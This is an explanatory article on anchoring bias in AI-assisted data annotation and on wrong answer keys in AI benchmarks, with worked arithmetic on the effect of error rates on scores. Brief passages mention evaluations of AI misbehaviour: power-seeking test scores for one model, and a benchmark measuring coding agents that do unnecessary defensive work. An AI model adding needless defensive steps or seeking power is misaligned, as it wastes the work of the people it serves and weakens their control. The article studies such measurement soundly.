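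A reversed key can make a safe model look dangerous. In the same project, Claude 3 Haiku scored 25% for power-seeking on questions written by people and 88% on questions written by a model. If the 88% was calculated with the reversed key, the true figure was 12%. The project doesn't attribute the gap to the key. The gap narrowed to a few points when a better model, prompted with topics from the human-written questions, generated new ones.

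### Newer test suites

People still often see the answer when they check an answer key. *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests whether misleading passages lead models to wrong answers, had two annotators review each of 150 questions. The annotators saw the correct answer, the tempting wrong answer and the passages, then answered three yes/no questions, including whether a passage clearly supported the correct answer. They had to write a note for every "no". Both annotators answered yes to all three for 149 of the 150 questions.

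The wording, the visible answer and the extra work for a "no" all favour approval, so the 99.3% is weak evidence that anyone read carefully. Agreement between the annotators is weak evidence too. If one said no once to a question and the other never did, their kappa on it would be exactly 0. The suite may still be nearly free of faults. Even if each annotator independently caught only one faulty question in ten, the pair would catch 19% of them, and finding one would suggest about five faulty questions in the sample, or 3.5%. The annotators took the underlying facts as correct, so they checked only how the passages were constructed.

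*A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) relied on one reviewer, a former teacher who was also an author of the paper. She judged 240 machine-written question-and-answer pairs, which she hadn't helped write, and was asked whether each answer was correct. Because she was the only reviewer, there is no second judgement to compare with hers.

Some developers require a fresh solution. For *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), an expert redid the calculation for every problem before finalizing its answer. The 436 problems also came from textbooks with printed answers, so the key didn't depend on a model's work.

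### AI auditors that find too many errors

Developers increasingly use models to look for wrong keys, but the models tend to overcorrect. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tests, flagged a question when at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. A verifier built on GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these questions against authoritative sources. It found the key wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. Replacing all 998 keys with the models' most common answer would have fixed 238 and made 653 correct keys wrong.

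Other audits confirm far more of their flags. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, had Claude Opus 5.5 choose its own answer before rating the key, then gave every flagged question to a second reviewer with instructions to defend the key. Of 136 flags, 125 survived. The second review is a sensible guard against overcorrection, but Claude could see the key in its prompt while choosing its answer. A separate prompt without the key would have been safer, as it was for GPT-4 on the maths questions. The audit also concentrated on questions where the models disagreed or were marked wrong, and included only 60 where all twelve matched the key, so it would have missed most wrong keys that the models reproduced.

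Doctors have supported some of these flags, but only in a small number of reviews. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of an AI auditor examined 1,047 test questions about medical calculations, and at least four of the five flagged each of 279 questions as suspicious. Physicians agreed that there was an error in all seven of their reviews. If only 65% of the flags were right, physicians who did not defer to the auditor at all would still agree in all seven reviews about one time in twenty.

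A more neutral check shows the reviewer both answers. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), workers looked at an item that an algorithm had flagged and said whether they saw the original label, the algorithm's label, both or neither. The counting rule was less neutral, because the original label needed support from three of five workers, so a panel without a majority counted as evidence of an error.

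Even a careful revision can leave errors in a benchmark. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found more faulty questions in two maths benchmarks that other researchers had already corrected. Some answers in the keys were wrong because they were calculated as if depreciation or percentage growth were linear. In other cases the key was right but the grading program made mistakes, such as accepting "4" but rejecting "4.00".

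### What a 10% error rate does to scores

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's keys are wrong. Let c be a model's accuracy on the sound questions and m the share of wrong keys that it happens to match. Then:

score = 0.9c + 0.1m

A model that always answers correctly never matches a wrong key, so it scores 90%. The table assumes that m is 0 and that the model is equally accurate on both kinds of question.

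| True accuracy | Score | Share of recorded mistakes that were right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.0% | 4% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 47% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 66% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 91% |

Wrong keys have little effect on the measured error rates of weak models, but they cause most of the recorded mistakes of strong ones. The model in the third row makes five times as many real mistakes as the one in the fourth, but only 1.3 times as many recorded ones (14.5% against 10.9%).

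Wrong keys can also reverse a ranking. If the model with 95% accuracy on sound questions matches 60% of the wrong keys, it scores 91.5%, higher than the model with 99% accuracy. It might match them because it makes the same mistakes as the benchmark's authors, or because it saw the key in training. But removing faulty questions doesn't always change the order. In *From Small to Large*, dropping all 125 faulty questions raised every model's accuracy by two or three percentage points, and the order changed only between two models that had been tied.

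Wrong keys also make models look overconfident, because confident right answers are marked wrong. Zhai and colleagues measured calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. After the changes, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points on the changed questions and from 45 to 36 on the whole exam. Phan and colleagues had interpreted high calibration errors on the original exam as a sign that models make things up, but some of that error probably came from the key.

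A score above the ceiling is also evidence about the keys. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA clearly saturated. If 10% of the Diamond keys were wrong, GPT-6 Astra would have to match at least 63% of the wrong ones to score that high. More likely, few of the keys are wrong, as the blind matches would predict. The remaining 3.7% is about seven questions, and someone would have to solve them without looking at either answer to learn whether the model or the key is wrong.

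## Designs that reduce the effect

GPQA's specialists answered each question before they saw the answer key, which made their review a blind-first design. Other designs show the suggestion but change what appears beside it or how much work it takes to accept it. Project teams can also measure the effect and allow for it when they analyse the labels.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a blind-first design with 199 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a pictured meal and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. In two versions of the task, a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In a third, participants saw the advice only after making a decision, which they could then revise. In the last two, they had to click a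 button to see the advice or wait 30 seconds for it.

Taken together, these three versions reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice immediately, but people still sometimes followed wrong advice when they would have decided better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most. These versions mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a project can't expect the same improvement from every annotator.

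Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found another drawback of having people answer before they see the AI's answer in *Who Goes First?*. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw an AI's answers with the X-ray, and the other saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed a diagnosis when it disagreed.

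The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so the blind-first group did not take some good advice as well as some bad. The group that saw the AI's answers from the start gained only a little accuracy, because it also followed more of the AI's mistakes. People find it hard to reverse a decision, and a first judgement can itself become an anchor. This matters less in annotation than in a clinic, because a project can use the first judgement as its label whether or not the annotator revises it.

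Both groups of radiologists took about the same time. Quick tasks may show a larger difference, since labelling objects in photographs took about twice as long when no class was proposed.

Annotators who know that a suggestion is coming may also enter a careless first answer. In the X-ray experiment, every answer defaulted to "no" and only about 7% of the findings were present, so someone who left all the first answers unchanged would have been right about 93% of the time. A form with no default answer would make this shortcut easier to detect.

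Some recent annotation projects have annotators make their first judgement without seeing model output. For *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a test of whether coding agents do unnecessary defensive work, two experts labelled each record without seeing each other's decisions or the automatic judge's prediction, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Annotators for *WhoSaidIt* also judged each text before anyone considered a model's output. A senior expert then reviewed some of the labels that a model disagreed with, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The expert also audited labels at random, which can uncover mistakes shared by the annotator and the model that a review of disagreements would miss. Neither project tested how much its design changed the labels.

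### Saving both judgements

A blind-first project should save the first and final judgements separately and calculate agreement on the first. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, first alone and then with an AI's scores and reasons in view. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 for the first scores and 0.50 for the final ones. Only the 0.38 measures independent agreement. If the final scores had overwritten the first, nobody could have told how much of the 0.50 came from everyone seeing the same AI output.

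If reference labels exist, the saved pairs also show which changes were improvements. Suppose annotators get 800 of 1,000 items right alone and 820 right after seeing suggestions. They may have corrected 30 mistakes and made 10 new ones, or corrected 120 and made 100. The suggestions influenced the labels far more in the second case, although the gain in accuracy is the same.

Annotators' final judgements, made after seeing the model's suggestions, can still serve as training data if they are more accurate than the first ones. Majority votes meant to cancel individual mistakes should use the first judgements, and so should evaluations of the model. Some annotators would change their answers on a second look even without a suggestion. Dong and colleagues had no group that rescored the videos without the AI, so they couldn't separate the AI's effect from that of practice.

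### Two conflicting answers

An annotator who sees two conflicting answers can't simply confirm a single suggestion. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used this approach to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models read each page separately, and the system accepts any field they agree on, such as a doctor's name or address, without review. When they differ, a person sees the page and both readings. A second pair of models and another person repeat the process, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

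On a test page with 380 fields, the two annotators corrected 70 and 100 fields, and the final reviewer, who had also been one of the annotators, corrected 16. The word error rate was between 4.4% and 14.1% for the individual models and fell to 0.3% after these corrections. Yi argues that showing two outputs reduces anchoring, but didn't compare this with showing one.

One of the two remaining errors involved the surname "Taibout", which was split by a hyphen at the end of a line. Both models in one pair read it as "Taitbout", so the system accepted that reading without review. In the other pair, one model read "Taitbout" and the other "Taihout", and the annotator chose "Taitbout". The annotator could have typed a correction, but a choice between two wrong answers can distract from the possibility that both are wrong.

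Accepting fields on which two models agree is safe only if the models rarely make the same mistake. Yi multiplies the error rates of one pair, 8.7% and 4.4%, and concludes that both models would give the same wrong answer on at most 0.4% of fields. That calculation assumes the models fail independently. If they made the same mistakes on the same fields, the figure could be as high as 4.4%. A check of 60 randomly chosen accepted fields found no errors, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of almost 5%. Berzak and colleagues proposed a more cautious scheme for treebanks, in which people would still review the analyses on which the parsers agree.

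### Hiding who gave which answer

A project can also hide the source of each label. *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026) did this with 1,615 claims from posts on a white supremacist forum. An expert and a language model each labeled the claims as worth fact-checking, factual but unimportant, or not factual. When they disagreed, or when the model's repeated answers were inconsistent, a second expert saw both labels in random order without knowing which was the model's.

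This judge sided with the first expert on 589 of 754 claims (78%) and with the model on 138 (18%). The judge rejected both answers on only 27 claims, even though there were just three possible labels. The judge might have made the same choices with the sources visible, because the first expert may have been right more often. Hiding the source can stop people from deferring to a reputation, but both labels remain visible and can still act as anchors.

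The kappa between the final labels and a set made entirely by people was 0.80. That figure overstates how well the method reproduces human annotation, because Ocampo and colleagues used the first expert's labels in both sets. The judge also never saw the 861 claims on which the first expert and the model agreed.

Hiding the source of the answers takes almost no effort. It works less well if the answers come with reasons, since the writing style may reveal that a model wrote them or show which answer the model prefers. It may also have little effect on some annotators, since telling crowdworkers that suggestions came from an AI barely changed how helpful they found them.

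### Making acceptance cost as much as rejection

In the emissions-table experiment, people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to type the correct value after a rejection. A project can remove this incentive to accept by requiring the same work for both answers. For example, annotators could choose a label from the full list even when they agree with the suggestion, or mark the passage that supports their decision.

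If accepting a suggestion takes extra work, most of that work falls on suggestions that were right. When annotators accept 900 of 1,000 suggestions, ten more seconds for each acceptance adds two and a half hours. Letting them reject with one click and sending the 100 rejected items to someone else would take less time overall if each correction takes under 90 seconds.

Beck and colleagues varied only how much effort it took to reject a label, so their experiment doesn't show that making acceptance harder works equally well. Extra clicks can also become routine. The MIT students who corrected parser output had to delete a mark beside every word they accepted, but they still approved many of the parser's mistakes.

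### Planting errors

To plant errors in *EduPanel*, Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They discarded 8 of these because the right score was unclear or required knowledge from outside the video. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong and instructed them to verify its scores, but did not tell them that anyone had altered the scores.

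The experts rated their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5, and Dong and colleagues counted a 1 or 2 as a caught error.

| AI score shown to the experts | Share of ratings that objected |
|---|---|
| Sound | 10% |
| Any planted error | 44% |
| Planted error of two points | 29% |
| Planted error of three points | 41% |
| Planted error of four points | 55% |

The experts had already scored the videos alone, so they could compare each AI score with their own. People who see the AI score first would probably catch fewer errors.

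A catch rate is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms. The AI's scores were wrong by two points or more in about 8% of cases. At that rate, 100 scores would produce about 13 objections, of which only three or four would concern a large error (8 × 0.44 = 3.5). An objection from one of these experts is therefore a good reason to have someone else check the score, but not to change it automatically.

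It is less clear how often the planted scores misled people. Experts revised 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error, compared with 17% after seeing a sound score. Dong and colleagues report that 17% of the scores revised after a planted error moved towards it, which would be about 11 of 312 ratings. But they calculate the matching figure for sound scores as a share of all ratings. If they did the same for planted errors, about four in five of the revisions made after seeing a planted error moved towards it.

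Suppose a project plants 100 errors and annotators accept 40. The undercorrection rate is 40%, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.096

If the model also made 500 real mistakes, and annotators miss them as often as they miss the planted errors, about 200 remain in the labels, with a margin of 50 either way. Halving that margin would take 400 planted errors. An individual annotator who saw only 20 planted errors and accepted 8 would have a margin of 21 percentage points, too wide for a fair comparison with colleagues. These margins assume that each planted error is an independent test, so the project's margin is wider if a few careless annotators account for most of the misses.

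Planted errors may not resemble real ones. In *EduPanel*, 39% of the AI's scores differed from the reference by less than two points, so most of its real errors were smaller than any of the planted ones. The catch rate fell as the planted errors got smaller, so experts would probably catch fewer than 44% of the real errors. The screening also removed errors that required outside knowledge, which people often miss. GPT-4.1 similarly accepted a real classifier's mistakes far more often than random ones. A project can make its test more realistic by planting mistakes that the model made on earlier items, once someone has established the right labels.

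Annotators may start looking for planted errors. More than a quarter of the scores in *EduPanel* were altered, so large errors were much more common than usual, and people search more carefully when targets are common. A project that always includes planted errors can accept this, since the extra care benefits all its labels. But annotators may relax after a one-off audit, in which case the audit will overstate how well they usually catch errors.

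The project can check whether annotators have started hunting for planted errors by seeing if they reject more correct suggestions after the planting begins. It also needs to record every planted error and remove it afterwards. Otherwise the 40 planted errors that annotators accepted would stay in the dataset.

### Warnings and pay

Warning people about anchoring takes less work than redesigning the task. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, tested a warning with analysts who assigned 13 topics to passages from school improvement plans. The analysts worked without suggestions, with a language model's suggestions, or with suggestions and a prominent warning. The warning included an explanation of anchoring bias, a statement that researchers had found it in annotators who saw such suggestions, and a request to be "extra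 critical".

| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Kappa between analysts | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The suggestions had raised agreement with the model by 19 points, and the warning removed only 2 of them. Analysts also worked fastest on the task with the warning, which suggests they weren't taking extra care. But they did that task last, so practice may have made them faster.

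The study had only six analysts, and the kappas come from two pairs. One pair agreed more after the warning (0.79 instead of 0.72) and the other agreed less (0.59 instead of 0.69). Differences in how often analysts assigned each topic were also too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment gives a project little reason to rely on a warning, though it can't show that warnings never work.

A warning doesn't tell annotators which suggestions are wrong, and they may believe they are already being critical. The *EduPanel* experts were told to verify, yet they did not object to 56% of planted errors. Bonus pay has had similarly limited results, even when fact-checkers could double their hourly rate by being accurate.

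### Votes that aren't independent

Researchers can account for shared influences when they combine judgements. In *JABER*, Yang and colleagues propose a method that tracks both whether a label is right and whether a bias is affecting the people or models that check it. Repeated approval then counts for less, because a shared bias could also explain it.

Suppose a label has a 60% chance of being right and there is a 50% chance that the checkers share a bias in its favour. Without the bias, a checker passes a right label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. With it, those figures rise to 95% and 73%. If three checkers in a row pass the label, the estimated chance that it is right is 97% when the bias is ignored and 82% when it is taken into account.

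Now suppose that another annotator, who is right 80% of the time, labels the item without seeing the proposed label and so is unaffected by the bias. If this annotator disagrees with the label, the chance that the label is right drops to 53%. The method that ignores the bias still puts the chance at 88%, so it would probably accept the label even though the evidence is close to even.

Yang and colleagues tested their method on 40 factual claims, using language models as judges and giving some of them a shared background note that was sometimes misleading. One claim said that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The first label, "false", was correct, but the note gave the date as 22 September. Two models followed the note, and the system switched to the wrong label. Although the system then estimated a 76% chance that this label was right, it also queried another model that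 hadn't seen the note, and that model's answer restored the correct label.

*JABER* made no errors on the 40 claims, and the version that ignored shared bias made one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A policy that used the same bias estimates but a fixed order of checks took the same steps and did equally well. The judges were models, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with human annotators.

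The method also needs good estimates of how strong the bias is and how reliable the judges are. Even then, it can't extract information the votes don't contain. On one set of deliberately misleading comparisons, model judges supported wrong first choices 68.5% of the time and right ones 68.8%. Their approval was therefore almost no evidence that a choice was right, however the votes were combined, and the only useful step would have been to find a different kind of judge.

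### An unaided sample

A project can estimate how far suggestions have shifted its labels by having annotators label a random sample of items unaided. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech in posts that combine text and images, did this with 500 new posts, which the original annotators labelled without the model's hints. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.57, compared with 0.59 for the posts labelled with hints. After filtering the labels, the researchers found a kappa of 0.94 for both sets and concluded that the hints had a negligible influence.

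Similar agreement between annotators with and without suggestions doesn't rule out a shift in the labels, because suggestions can lower accuracy while barely changing kappa, as in the model of unexamined acceptance. A better comparison would check how often annotators gave each label, and how often their label matched the model's prediction, with and without suggestions.

Suppose annotators match the suggestion on 85% of items when they can see it, but on only 70% in a random unaided sample. The share of suggestions they accept unexamined, a, is then about one half:

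a = (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5

With a sample of 500 items, the 70% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a could be between 0.42 and 0.56. If unaided labelling takes twice as long as confirming, labelling 500 of 10,000 items unaided adds 5% to the total labelling time.

The sample is less useful for rare labels. If 2% of replies are harmful, it will contain about ten of them, too few to measure anything but a very large shift. Annotators may also carry over habits from items with suggestions, so it is safer to mix in the unaided items from the start or give them to people who haven't seen any suggestions. Like bias subtraction, this method can correct the overall share of each label but can't identify which individual labels are wrong.

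### When verification labelling is the better choice

Independent labels take longer to produce, and they contain errors too. Czech annotators took longer to parse sentences from scratch than to correct a draft, and were no more accurate. In one of the *EduPanel* videos, the narrator said that DNA replicates during prophase I of meiosis, but it replicates earlier, in interphase. The AI flagged this error, but all 12 experts missed it when working alone, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. Dong and colleagues found at most 16 cases in which the AI flagged something the experts had overlooked.

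If suggestions are accurate enough, their accuracy also outweighs the loss of independence between annotators. Suppose unaided annotators are right 80% of the time, suggestions are right 95% of the time, and annotators accept half of them unexamined. A majority vote of three is then right 94.1% of the time, compared with 89.6% for three unaided annotators. But the suggestions alone would be right 95% of the time, so the annotators would make the labels slightly worse.

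People improve on the suggestions only if they fix more wrong ones than they spoil right ones. If s is the share of suggestions that are right, U the undercorrection rate and O the overcorrection rate, and annotators replace every wrong suggestion they reject with the right label, checking helps when:

(1 − s)(1 − U) > sO

If s is 95% and U is 40%, as in the audit, O must be below about 3.2%. The dependent verifiers of death certificates met this condition, rejecting about 1.3% of correct codes. A project can estimate U and O by planting errors among suggestions it knows are correct.

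Verification labelling is the better choice for training data when checking passes this test and costs less than producing equally good labels from scratch. It suits transcription, where an annotator can compare each word with the page, and tasks with long lists of categories, where people forget some of the options. It is a poor choice for measuring the accuracy of the model that made the suggestions or how much people's opinions differ. A project that needs labels for both training and measurement can verify most of its training data and have annotators label the test set without suggestions.
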